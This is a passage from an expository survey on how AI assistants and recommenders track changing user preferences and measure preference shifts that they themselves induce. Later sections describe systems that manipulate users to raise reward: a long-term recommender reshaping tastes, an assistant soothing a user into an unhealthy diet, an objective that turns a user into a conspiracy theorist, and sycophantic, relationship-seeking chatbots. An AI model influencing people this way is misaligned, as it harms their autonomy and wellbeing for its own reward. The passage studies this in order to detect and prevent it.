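The example also treats all moods as short. Suppose instead that one mood in ten is long, such as one brought on by a busy season at work, and has a 95% chance of continuing from each session to the next. After ten contrary sessions, the probability of a lasting change rather than a mood is then 79%, compared with more than 99% in the original example. Long moods are the hardest case for any method that relies on counting.

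The spacing of the sessions also matters, because three contrary sessions in one afternoon may all come from the same bad day, while three sessions a week apart are less likely to share a cause. The example also leaves out gradual change, new moods that begin during the run, and any effect of the assistant's own answers on the user.

Better estimates of how long moods last would require records of real people. In *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected daily logs from 42 people over 28 to 44 days. The participants labeled their own moods for some events, and the benchmark tests whether models can predict a person's mood at a given event. The paper points out that an assistant can infer a preference correctly and still ignore the user's current mood. The logs might also show how long moods last, though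 a few weeks are too short to confirm that a change is permanent.

### Changes that follow the context

When a preference reverses and then comes back, the user may have two stable preferences for different contexts, rather than a passing mood or a lasting change. Recording the context can reveal this quickly. Suppose a user picks short answers in all six sessions on a phone and detailed answers in all four at a desk. If the device made no difference, the chance that the six short choices would fall exactly on the six phone sessions is 1 in 210. But an assistant that checks 20 such features will still find a match by chance for up to about one user in ten, so it should confirm the pattern in later sessions before relying on it.

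*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called MemPABench. It covers 14 preferences about how a user likes to be helped, such as reply length and whether the assistant may act without approval. Each preference has one setting for work and one for personal life. The four simulated users are based on characters in television comedies, with names and places changed so that a model cannot recognise them. The work and personal settings differ in 18 of the 56 combinations of user and preference.

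Each user has 99 sessions over four months. In 94 of them, the assistant learns from the user's reactions to what it does. In the other five, something goes wrong and the user changes one setting. For example, a user whose assistant sent a message too early may want to approve similar messages from then on. The table shows average results for four language models. Guessing would pick the right setting 45.2% of the time.

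| Memory | Right setting | Right in both contexts when they differ | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| A file of notes, read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| The right setting supplied | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

The file of notes more than doubled the models' success at following changes, but it made them worse at keeping the two contexts apart. For 26.9% of the preferences that differ between contexts, the models used one context's setting in the other. One user asked, during a personal session, to deal with one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and three of the four models then applied it at work in every run, although the user wanted related tasks organised together there.

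The two results probably have a common cause. A memory that applies each correction everywhere adapts quickly when a preference changes, but it also treats a difference between contexts as a change. Storing the context with each note would help if the assistant also looked for further evidence before applying the note in other contexts. The test covers only 18 differing preferences and 20 changes across four invented users, so the exact percentages matter less than the opposite directions of the two effects.

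Mem0 made little difference because it seldom found the relevant evidence. Li and colleagues examined the information given to the models before a sample of decisions. It included an applicable preference in 54% of cases with the file of notes, but in only 7 of 334 cases (2%) with Mem0 and two other systems that search stored messages or notes. In two cases the team traced in detail, all three systems had stored the user's objection but failed to retrieve it.

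### Reasons and end dates

Users often give a reason for a change, and that reason can be more informative than several sessions of behaviour. In the worked example, a passing mood and a lasting change are equally likely after three contrary sessions. If people in a passing mood mention a deadline ten times as often as people whose preference has changed for good, a single mention moves the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of mood. A reason can also suggest when the old preference will return, since a deadline passes on a known day and a broken leg heals within a few months.

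An assistant can store a temporary preference with an end date. The preference counts fully until that date, and then the usual one returns. Exponential decay is a poor substitute because it weakens an interest in cruises while the user is still planning one and leaves some of that interest after the trip. The end date is only an estimate, since trips and deadlines move, so when it arrives, the assistant should look for signs that the need has ended.

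*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle preferences that expire. The benchmark, a successor to PersonaMem, is built from more than a million social media events covering 200 users over 30 days. About 5% of the events are explicit signals such as likes and comments, and the rest are implicit, mostly skipped posts. GPT-5.5 turned these records into detailed user profiles, posts and conversations.

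The team used a points system to decide which preferences belong in a profile. Each explicit event that supports a preference adds one point, and each implicit event adds half a point. A long-term preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit. A short-term one needs only three. The lower threshold is reasonable because a short-term preference has less time to gather evidence, and a mistake about it doesn't last. These thresholds suit a busy social media feed, but a developer in the Google study would take about five months to give 20 recognisable signals of any kind.

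The team also sorted 1,554 sustained interests by how they developed over the month.

| Type | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforced | 77% | The user keeps returning to the subject |
| Diminishing | 13% | Interest fades |
| Emerging | 8% | A new interest grows |
| Bursty | 1% | A brief spike |

The table cannot show how common passing moods are, because the analysis covers interests that lasted, which probably excludes most brief spikes. Thirty days is also too short to tell a new long-term interest from a long mood. To protect privacy, the source data pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and draws each synthetic user's events from that pool, so when an interest seems to fade, the earlier and later events may come from different people.

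The tests on expired preferences are more useful because the benchmark specifies when each short-term preference ends. In one test, the user asks a question after the end date, and a judge model checks whether the answer still relies on the old preference. GPT-5.5 scored about 80% with a written summary of the user and 73% with the whole history. With Mem0 it scored 57%, and 51.4% of its answers relied on the expired preference. In typical failures, the answer treated old interests, such as cruise planning or shipping a car, as current. Coding agents that searched the history themselves scored about 65% to 68%, so finding the old evidence did not ensure that they recognised it as out of date.

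A system could pass this test by ignoring short-term preferences altogether. Another test makes that harder by asking models to rank posts both before and after a preference expires, with higher scores when the right posts are near the top. The order of the methods changed on this test, with GPT-5.5 scoring 46% with the written summary, 56% with the whole history and 58% with Mem0. Jiang and colleagues note that summaries lose the details needed to rank similar posts, which may explain much of the drop. The summary may also have avoided expired preferences partly by leaving out short-term ones while they still mattered.

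### When to ask the user

If the evidence remains unclear, the assistant can ask the user. A question takes the user's time, so it makes sense only when the answer is likely to prevent a mistake that would be worse than the interruption.

Let p be the probability that the preference has changed for good. Suppose asking costs 1, keeping an outdated preference costs 4, and replacing a preference that still holds costs 6. The expected costs are then

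- 4p for keeping the old preference
- 6(1 − p) for replacing it
- 1 for asking, if the user's answer settles the matter

Asking is cheaper than keeping the old preference when 4p > 1, so p must be above 25%. It is cheaper than replacing it when 6(1 − p) > 1, so p must be below about 83%. The assistant should therefore ask when the probability of a change lies between 25% and 83%. In general, if asking costs c, an outdated preference costs k and a false update costs m, the range is

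c/k < p < 1 − c/m.

In the worked example, allowing for chance, the probability of lasting change is 24% after two contrary sessions and 40% after three. The assistant should keep the old preference for the first two sessions and ask after the third. If it had not asked by the sixth, the probability would be 85%, high enough to update without asking. An assistant that could never ask should update once the probability exceeds 60%, which would happen after the fifth session. At 60%, the expected harm from wrongly updating equals the expected harm from wrongly keeping the old preference.

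The benefit of asking is also greatest at 60%. The expected loss there without a question is 2.4, so a question that burdens the user by more than 2.4 is never worthwhile. Questions about minor preferences can easily exceed that limit. A wrong guess about the tone of one email does little harm, and the user may find the question more annoying than the mistake. Errors are much more harmful when an assistant is about to cancel a subscription or book a flight, so the range in which it should ask is wider.

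These figures assume the user always answers correctly. If the answer is wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss from asking rises to 1 + 0.1 × [4p + 6(1 − p)], and the range of p in which asking is the best choice shrinks to 38%–76%.

How burdensome a question is also depends on the person and on how many questions the assistant has already asked. MemPABench treats repeated questions and unnecessary confirmations as a burden even if the assistant completes the task. The assistant has to learn whether someone wants to be consulted, and this preference may differ between work and personal life. When several stored preferences are in doubt, the assistant should ask about the one whose answer would help the most, and only when a request depends on it.

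Current models sometimes ask too few questions. Some MemPABench users want the assistant to ask for missing information, but even when Li and colleagues told the models to do this, the models mostly asked too little and acted on assumptions. Developers may therefore need to enforce a rule for when to ask in the assistant's software, as well as including it in the instructions.

### Provisional updates and people's own forecasts

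An assistant can also act on a possible change without treating it as permanent. After the first request for short answers, it can save a note such as "short answers this week" and leave the old note in place. If the user keeps choosing short answers, the assistant extends the new note and eventually makes it permanent. Otherwise the new note expires. Jiang and colleagues likewise say that a memory system needs to be able to keep a preference tentative, as well as promote it, reduce its weight or ignore it.

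A mistaken update does less harm if it is provisional, because the old preference is easy to restore. If the penalty for a false update falls from 6 to 2, the assistant should ask only when p is between 25% and 50%. Above 50%, it can make the provisional change without asking. In the worked example, it would ask after the third contrary session but not after the fourth.

The weakness of this approach is that a user who accepts short answers may not have bothered to complain. The assistant should sometimes offer the detailed version again before making the change permanent. It should also limit the provisional note to the context in which the evidence appeared.

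A system can ask users whether they want short answers just this week or from now on, but they may not be able to predict how long the change will last. Research on affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own future feelings, has generally found that people overestimate how long their emotional reactions will last. Someone having a stressful week may sincerely answer "from now on" and be wrong.

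The assistant can treat such an answer as evidence, not as final. Suppose 90% of people with a lasting change would say "from now on", but so would 40% of people in a passing mood. Starting from even odds, that answer raises the probability of a lasting change only to 69%. The other answer, "just this week", lowers it to 14%. If people tend to overestimate how long a change will last, the assistant can trust them more when they call it temporary.

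Users can probably answer questions about their circumstances more accurately than questions about their future preferences. A user may not know whether they will still want short answers in March, but they usually know when a project ends or whether a new job is permanent. The assistant can use that information to set an end date for the preference and check again then.

As a direct test, researchers could select the participants in the HorizonBench survey whose ratings had just moved sharply and compare their forecasts with what they reported afterwards. If these people expected the new ratings to last but many of the ratings soon returned to their old level, an assistant should give less weight to the answer "from now on".

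## Measuring preference change caused by the system

A user who asks for short answers "from now on" may mean it, but the assistant may have caused that preference by shortening its answers for weeks beforehand. The methods described so far cannot detect this because they estimate only what a person wants at each moment. An induced change is one that would not have happened without the system's outputs, so detecting it requires comparing what the person wants with what they would have wanted if the outputs had been different.

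### The exposure feedback loop

Suppose a user of a video app leans 55 to 45 towards cooking videos over travel videos. The app estimates this correctly and shows only cooking. Each video moves the preference 5% of the remaining way towards what the app showed, so after n videos the share for cooking is

1 − 0.45 × 0.95^n.

After 20 videos, the user leans 84 to 16 toward cooking. A perfect tracker would report 57 after the first video, 59 after the second, and eventually 84, and every report would be correct. The app's predictions would even improve, because the guess that the user will choose cooking is right 55% of the time at the start and 84% by the end. A developer who monitored only accuracy would conclude that the system was learning the user's preferences better.

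The result depends on the app's policy, the rule it uses to decide what to show. If nothing else influences the user, 20 videos have the following effects.

| What the app shows | Share for cooking after 20 videos |
|---|---|
| Only cooking | 84% |
| Either kind at random, with equal chances | 52% on average |
| Only travel | 20% |

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) analyses a similar loop, in which people move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike. With a single user, a system can keep its total loss of reward small by finding any item the user is at all inclined to like and recommending it forever, because the user comes to like it more. It is harder to serve content that people enjoy without changing their preferences much. The system also has to recommend items to learn what a user likes, and those recommendations already shift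 the user's preferences. The paper gives conditions under which a system can still recover the initial preference from the user's reactions.

### Why a log shows only the sum

Natural change can look exactly like this loop. Let u_t be the user's share for cooking, and let x_t be 1 if the app shows a cooking video and 0 if it shows a travel video. Suppose the user has also just moved into a flat with a good kitchen, which pulls the preference towards cooking at a rate b, while the videos have an influence a:

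u_(t+1) − u_t = b(1 − u_t) + a(x_t − u_t).

If the app always shows cooking, x_t is always 1 and the right-hand side becomes (a + b)(1 − u_t). We can then estimate from the log that a + b is 0.05, but not a and b separately. The change may be due entirely to the videos or entirely to the kitchen. More data from the same policy would only give a more precise estimate of the sum.

If the app sometimes shows travel videos, we can separate the two rates. For users with the same lean, the average change after a cooking video exceeds the average change after a travel video by exactly *a*. But this works only if the app's choice of video is independent of how the user's preferences are already changing. Recommenders are designed to show people what they are about to want, so a simple comparison would attribute to the recommender changes that would have happened anyway.

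Counting every click on a recommendation as an effect of the recommender can overstate its influence at least fourfold. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) estimated that at least 75% of these clicks would likely have happened anyway, for example through search. They looked for products that suddenly attracted many direct visitors while direct visits to the products recommended beside them did not jump, so any extra visits to the recommended products were probably due to the recommendations. They measured visits to product pages, which are much easier to observe than tastes.

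### Randomised exposure

Choosing some of the content at random is the most reliable way to break the link between what users want and what they see. A change detector needs occasional exploration, which can also serve this purpose if the system records how likely it was to show each option.

Many systems already make random choices. A language model asked the same question twice usually gives two different answers. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, treat each such interaction as a "micro experiment" on one person. Suppose an assistant gives a warm answer to a certain request 80% of the time and a neutral one 20% of the time. If it logs an alternative answer and how likely that answer was relative to the one it gave, an analyst can compare people who happened to get the warm answer with people who happened to get the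 neutral one. The analyst does not need to know why the assistant favours warm answers for these users.

The estimate includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany warmth in the assistant's answers, such as greater length, so it doesn't isolate the effect of warmth itself. It is still suitable for a developer deciding whether to make the assistant warmer.

Single exposures are also a weak test of influence on preferences. In the video example, replacing one travel video with a cooking video changes the probability of the user's next choice by only five percentage points. With one follow-up choice per person, an experiment would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. The effect of 20 videos is much larger, so it makes more sense to randomly assign people to whole policies and keep those policies in place for weeks.

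### What a holdout group measures

A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of users who receive a different policy, such as popular items instead of personalised ones. Suppose that over three months, preferences shift by an average of 0.30 in the main group and 0.10 in the holdout group. Randomisation makes the groups alike on average in everything except the policy, so the difference of 0.20 estimates the average effect of the main policy relative to the holdout policy. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 500 users, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.32.

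This difference does not show how the system affected any single user. The system might have moved every user by 0.20, or moved one in five by 1 and the rest not at all. It might also have moved 60% of users by 0.5 and the other 40% by 0.25 in the opposite direction. The difference also does not show that the system caused two thirds of each user's change.

The 0.10 isn't what would have happened with no system either, because people in the holdout still saw videos. If those were cooking and travel videos chosen at random, they influenced people too. People in the holdout also know people who use the main system. If their friends start talking about cooking, their own interest may grow, and the experiment will understate the main policy's influence.

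*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (Zheng and Zhao, 2025) defines this kind of error as the effect measured in a partial rollout minus the effect of a full one. In one case, a new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before launch but a positive one afterwards. One possible reason is that creators redesigned their images only once most users could see the new format. Another is that the model serving a small test group is trained mostly on other people's behaviour. Zheng and Zhao suggest training each group's model only on that group's data, which is expensive, and testing at several rollout sizes to see whether the effect grows. Their cases measure engagement, but tastes can spread between users in a similar way.

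The length of the experiment also matters, because a two-week test can miss a slow change or make a brief reaction look lasting. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry experiments, the music service Pandora found that changing the number of adverts could have more than twice the effect after a year that it had after two months. When YouTube diversified its home page, the number of daily viewers rose, and the effect kept growing during an experiment of more than four months. Effects can also fade. In a Microsoft experiment with about 300,000 users per group, described in *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a new page shown at first launch reduced visits to the regular page in the first week, but there was no significant difference by the end of the third.

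### Changes in choice and changes in preference

These industry experiments measure behaviour, and a system can change behaviour without changing what people want. If an app puts a travel video at the top of the screen, more people will watch it. When the app moves the video back down, they may immediately return to their earlier choices.

In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of how Netflix displays titles from users' underlying taste. Their model of two million users gives each title a value based on the user's viewing history, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. To check the model, they ran a randomised experiment that made some categories more or less prominent. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with the switching they observed.

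The model estimates that recommending a title to an average Netflix user triples the chance that they watch it. Users whom Netflix selects for a recommendation are much more likely to watch the title than average users who don't see the recommendation. About 51% of this gap exists because the selected users were already more interested, 7% comes from the effect a recommendation has on anyone, and the remaining 42% arises because the selected users respond more strongly to the recommendation.

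These results concern what people watch and don't show whether Netflix changed their tastes. The model infers a person's taste from past viewing, which past recommendations helped determine, so its estimate of underlying taste may already include the effects of those recommendations.

Even a lasting change in behaviour may not reflect a change in the person. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. Engagement remained higher after the campaign ended, and the evidence suggests this was because the recommender had learned from users' behaviour during the campaign and changed their feeds.

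To test for a change in preference, researchers could therefore end the experiment by giving both groups the same menu, chosen by a recommender that has not learned from either group. If the groups still choose differently, their preferences probably differ. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly proposes comparing people's choices "in a fixed decision context" when their preferences are not directly observable. Repeating the test a month later would show whether the difference lasts.

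### Predicting influence before deployment

A holdout measures influence only after a policy has had time to affect people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting this influence beforehand. As in matrix factorisation, they represent the user's tastes at time t as a vector u_t and each item as a vector x, and they model the item's value to the user as u_t·x.

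One approach starts by training a neural network on past records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates the user's next preferences, and an assumed rule for how people choose turns these into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones, so this approach doesn't require direct measurements of preferences.

To predict the effect of a new policy, the system then simulates it. It picks a set of items as the new policy would, draws a choice from the predicted preferences, adds that choice to the history and estimates the preferences again. Repeating these steps many times gives a range of possible futures for each user. The method works only if the training data comes from sufficiently varied policies. With data from a single policy, the network could not separate natural from induced change, as with the log in the cooking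 example.

The last part is a penalty. Carroll and colleagues choose some "safe shifts", ways for preferences to develop that they trust not to be especially harmful. One is no change from the initial preferences u_0. The other is the change that would occur if the user saw random recommendations, u_t^rnd, which they use as an approximation of having no recommender. The new policy is trained to maximise the sum over time of

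u_t·x_t + ν₁(u_0·x_t) + ν₂(u_t^rnd·x_t),

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of the safe shifts. A policy scores well if people like what they choose now and would also have liked it with the preferences they started with or would have developed under random recommendations.

The team tested this on simulated users whose preferences drift towards those they expect the recommender to satisfy. The table shows the average total value of the chosen items over ten steps, judged by each set of preferences. A short-sighted recommender considers only the next choice, and a long-term one uses reinforcement learning to maximise the total.

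| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender satisfied its users best, but only because it had changed their preferences. Their choices had a value of −0.08 when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty raised this value to 6.21 but lowered current satisfaction by about 30%. The short-sighted recommender also changed its users' preferences, though less, so a recommender can influence users even when it ignores the future.

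These results used the true rules of the simulation, which a real developer would not know. When the team trained the penalised long-term policy on the learned model instead, the policy did almost as well, scoring 5.48 by current preferences and 5.61 by initial ones. However, the learned model badly underestimated the harm from the long-term policy without a penalty. It estimated that this policy would score 1.28 by initial preferences and 2.05 by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations, when both true values were negative. It still ranked this policy below the penalised one, so it could be used to compare policies.

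Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulation in which the recommender benefits from changing users' preferences, because some preferences make users easier to predict. They note that real settings may differ and that real preferences are probably more complicated. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work, but it does not measure how much real recommenders change people's preferences.

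### Who chooses the safe changes

The penalty depends on which changes count as safe, and neither option is neutral. Using initial preferences as the standard discourages all change, including changes people want. Someone who joins a music service to learn about jazz hopes to have different tastes in a year. Carroll and colleagues add the second standard because they acknowledge that a system should not try to keep people as they are.

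Random recommendations, however, depend on the catalogue. If 80% of the app's videos are about cooking, a random selection moves the average user in the example from 55% to 71% in 20 videos. The method would then treat a strong shift towards cooking as natural, although the company decided which videos to stock. Ideally, the method would compare users with people who know about everything available and choose freely, but nobody has data on such people.

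*Constructive Alignment* also measures influence against a reference policy and suggests limiting how far and how fast a system may move someone from the path they would take under that policy. It points out that the right reference depends on culture and on the person's stage of development. Minimizing influence would be an odd goal for a children's reading app, for example.

The weights are another choice. Carroll and colleagues weighted all three terms equally, so two thirds of the objective concerned preferences other than the user's current ones. With the penalty, the long-term recommender served content that suited users' initial preferences (a score of 6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). Some users would welcome this, but others would find the content out of date.

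By default, the developer chooses both the standard and the weights, and may earn more when users become easier to satisfy. At a minimum, the developer should publish both choices and report results against several standards, because the same policy may look harmless by one standard and manipulative by another. Users could also say which of their tastes they are happy for the system to develop.

### Whether ratings stay fixed

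Experiments with people show that recommendations can quickly affect ratings, but they don't always show that tastes have changed. *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested the assumption that a person's enjoyment of each kind of content stays fixed. Participants read 50 comics from five series and rated each comic from 1 to 9. One group of 40 people saw the series in rotation, while another group of 38 read all ten comics from one series before moving on to the next. Both groups read the same comics, so their average ratings should match if preferences are fixed.

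Within half an hour, ratings were higher in the rotating order than in the block order by 0.57 points for a liberal political series, 0.45 for a conservative one and 0.29 for a family series. The differences for the other two series were small and not significant. Daily comic readers gave every series higher ratings when they read it in a block, while occasional readers preferred the rotation. For the office series, the average difference was only 0.05 because the effects in the two groups nearly cancelled out, at −0.65 for daily readers and 0.55 for the others.

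The evidence is weaker than the reported confidence intervals suggest. Liu and colleagues calculated them by resampling individual ratings, which treats one person's ratings as independent even though some people rate everything higher than others do. Judging by the reported spread of people's total scores, the overall gap between the groups, about 0.3 points per comic, has a standard error of around 0.25, so it could easily be due to chance. The contrast between daily and occasional readers is larger and harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from a follow-up analysis with only about 20 people per group. Reading 50 comics in one sitting is also tiring, as Liu and colleagues note, and people who read in blocks saw some series only when they were fresh and others only when they were tired.

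A displayed prediction can shift ratings too. This effect is known as anchoring: people's judgements move towards a number they have just seen. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* reports three laboratory experiments on it. Someone who would have given a programme three stars may give it four after seeing a prediction of 4.5. If the system then learns from that rating, it treats its own prediction as partly confirmed.

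It is unclear how much of this is a change in enjoyment and how much is a change in how people fill in the scale. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that showing the prediction as a graphic instead of a number reduced the effect but did not remove it. They also found that the effect arises partly because the prediction and the rating use the same scale. That part, at least, is probably a change in how people rate, because changing the scale should not affect how much someone enjoyed a programme. Developers can reduce the problem by hiding the prediction until the user has rated the item.

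### Changes after talking to language models

Experiments with language models have measured changes in opinion and changes in what people want from AI. The results on opinions are mixed. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations shifted opinions compared with a control group, even when the model had no instructions to persuade. The largest shift was 0.96 points, in the "not far enough" condition. The "too far" condition shifted opinions by 0.38 points in the other direction. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people's stated opinions barely changed after they debated a model over several turns.

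The choice of control group determines what such experiments measure. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control participants also talk to a chatbot, but about travel, so the comparison isolates the effect of discussing the political topic. Timing also matters, because a shift measured right after a conversation could be a passing mood. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations over four weeks, points out that many earlier studies measured opinions immediately after a single conversation.

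Evidence about what people want from AI is more relevant to assistants. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for future conversations, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

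People's first choices suggest that talking to the AI did little to make them prefer it. Among the people in the final analysis, the share who wanted an AI rose by only about two points from 68% in the AI group, but fell from 62% to 46% in the human group. Most of the gap therefore came from people who talked to a human and became more willing to do so again. The groups' different starting points also suggest that the exclusions, which were more common in the human group, left the groups slightly unequal.

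In a 28-day trial with 981 people, Shi and colleagues asked them to talk to ChatGPT every day. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned personal topics and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those free to choose. Among those assigned non-personal topics, it went from 20.2% to 19.0%. This is good evidence that the content of the conversations matters, since everyone used the same assistant. But the groups already differed by as much as 11 points at the start, more than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. Fewer than 1,000 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final analysis, so dropout may have made the groups less comparable, although the statistical model adjusted for the initial answers.

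These shifts may reflect new information more than new tastes. After five minutes with an AI, participants rated its emotional support about one point higher than they had expected. They may have wanted a supportive listener who doesn't judge them all along, and changed their minds only about where to find one. The AI would still have induced that change, even if what they wanted stayed the same.

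The assistant's style also affects users' preferences. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for four weeks of weekday conversations. At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but the gap was only four points by the twentieth session. Yet people who had used the relationship-seeking versions ended the month with a 5.8-point stronger intention to seek AI companionship.

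Liking and wanting thus diverged, which makes the preference harder to identify. About 23% of participants came to like their AI less but feel sadder when conversations ended. For these people, a tracker based on enjoyment ratings would show a weakening preference, while one based on signs of attachment would show a growing one. Kirk and colleagues estimate that relationship-seeking behaviour by the AI caused this pattern in one additional person for every 23 exposed to it.

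Whether the model remembers the user seems to matter less than its style or the amount of contact. Giving the model access to earlier conversations had little effect on most of Kirk and colleagues' measures. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Tailored to you*, where 992 people asked an assistant for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Participants felt closer to the assistant with every session, at about the same rate whether or not it had personal information about them.

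That result also shows that a holdout comparison can miss a change shared by all groups. Closeness rose in every group, but comparing personalised with ordinary assistants gives an effect of roughly zero. Since everyone talked to an AI, the experiment cannot show whether the conversations caused the rise or people became used to the questionnaire. A group that discussed the same topics with a person, or wrote about them in a diary, would help separate these explanations.

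Effects on life outside the conversation may matter more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found the effect its title describes in a three-week study of assistants that flatter their users. In *Tailored to you*, people who used the ordinary assistant or the one with memory became less comfortable asking friends for advice, but those whose assistant was given their answers to an initial survey did not.

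Both month-long trials took their final measurements when the conversations ended. To find out whether the new preferences outlast the exposure, researchers would have to ask the same people again after several weeks without the assistant.

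## Which preferences to serve when earlier and later ones conflict

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences a system should serve when those preferences change. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her some fast food.

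Better tracking doesn't settle which of Alice's preferences to serve. Even if the assistant knew exactly what she wanted earlier and what she wants now, and knew that she was sincere both times, it would still have to either refuse or place the order.

In a second version of the case, the assistant influences Alice's preferences. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her health worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with an unhealthy diet, an outcome that might have horrified her at the start.

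### A model in which the system can change the user

Researchers often describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the system observes a state s and takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ and earns a reward R(s, a, s′). The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, and R never changes.

Carroll and colleagues define a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, in which the reward function depends on the user's preference state θ. It has five parts:

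- a set of states S
- a set Θ of preference states that the user could have
- a set of actions A
- a rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state and next preference state
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each preference state

In this model, the preference state θ covers anything that affects how the user judges an outcome, including beliefs and moods. The next state θ′ depends on the system's action a, so the system can change what the user wants.

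Two preference states may give the same step different rewards, and the model does not specify which of them counts. If no policy is best according to every preference state the user could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous". The developer then has to add an objective (a rule for scoring whole histories), and choosing it is a moral decision.

### How the choice of objective changes the best policy

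In the paper's main example, a system can leave a user named Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If it later leaves him alone for a step, he returns to his original views. Bob's rewards for each step depend on his preferences.

| Bob's preferences | System leaves him alone | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
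| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the objective scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Over H steps, leaving him alone scores 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores −100 at the first step, when he still objects, and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100H − 200. Leaving him alone scores higher over two steps (20 to 0), but influencing him scores higher over three (100 to 30) and over ten (800 to 100).

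Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for deterministic problems with two preference states, where the user cannot return to the first state after leaving it. If the average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, causing the change scores higher under this objective whenever the horizon is long enough. The result holds even if the user strongly objects at first, though a stronger objection requires a longer horizon.

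One could reply that −100 understates Bob's objection if he really hates the idea. To prevent the influence, his objection to the first step would have to exceed 90H − 100, which is 800 over ten steps and 8,900 over 100 steps. But Bob the conspiracy theorist could inflate his ratings in the same way, and then neither set of numbers would measure how much he cares.

Adding the rewards also assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale. Suppose a user gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, but after being influenced gives 25 and 20. The user prefers to be left alone in both states. Maximising the total reward still favours influence at every step but the last, because the influenced user rates everything more highly.

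Judging every step by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he still holds his original views when the system learns his preferences. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the best policy by this standard is to keep him one and to change him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining on new feedback may not end it, because Bob would ask for more of the same.

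Serving a user's initial preferences can also lead to a change the user regrets. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. He comes to hate being a poet, but the assistant keeps pushing because it still judges by his initial preferences.

### Eight objectives and where they fail

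Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | What it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, judged by the user's preferences at that step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | All steps, judged by the user's preferences at the end | Favours any influence that the user ends up approving strongly enough, and manipulates Bob even over a single step |
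| Initial reward | All steps, judged by the user's preferences at the start | Locks in early preferences, and makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step, judged by the preferences the user would have had by then if the system had done nothing | Cannot aim for improvements beyond that natural path, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only for policies that leave the user's preferences on their natural path | Rules out helpful influence, and often permits only inaction |
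| Myopic reward | The next step only, judged by current preferences | Still favours clickbait, and cannot plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | All steps, judged by one preference state that the developer considers correct | Someone has to pick that state, and serving it can still move the user away from it |
| ParetoUD | Policies that every reachable preference state rates at least as highly as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on | Often permits only inaction |

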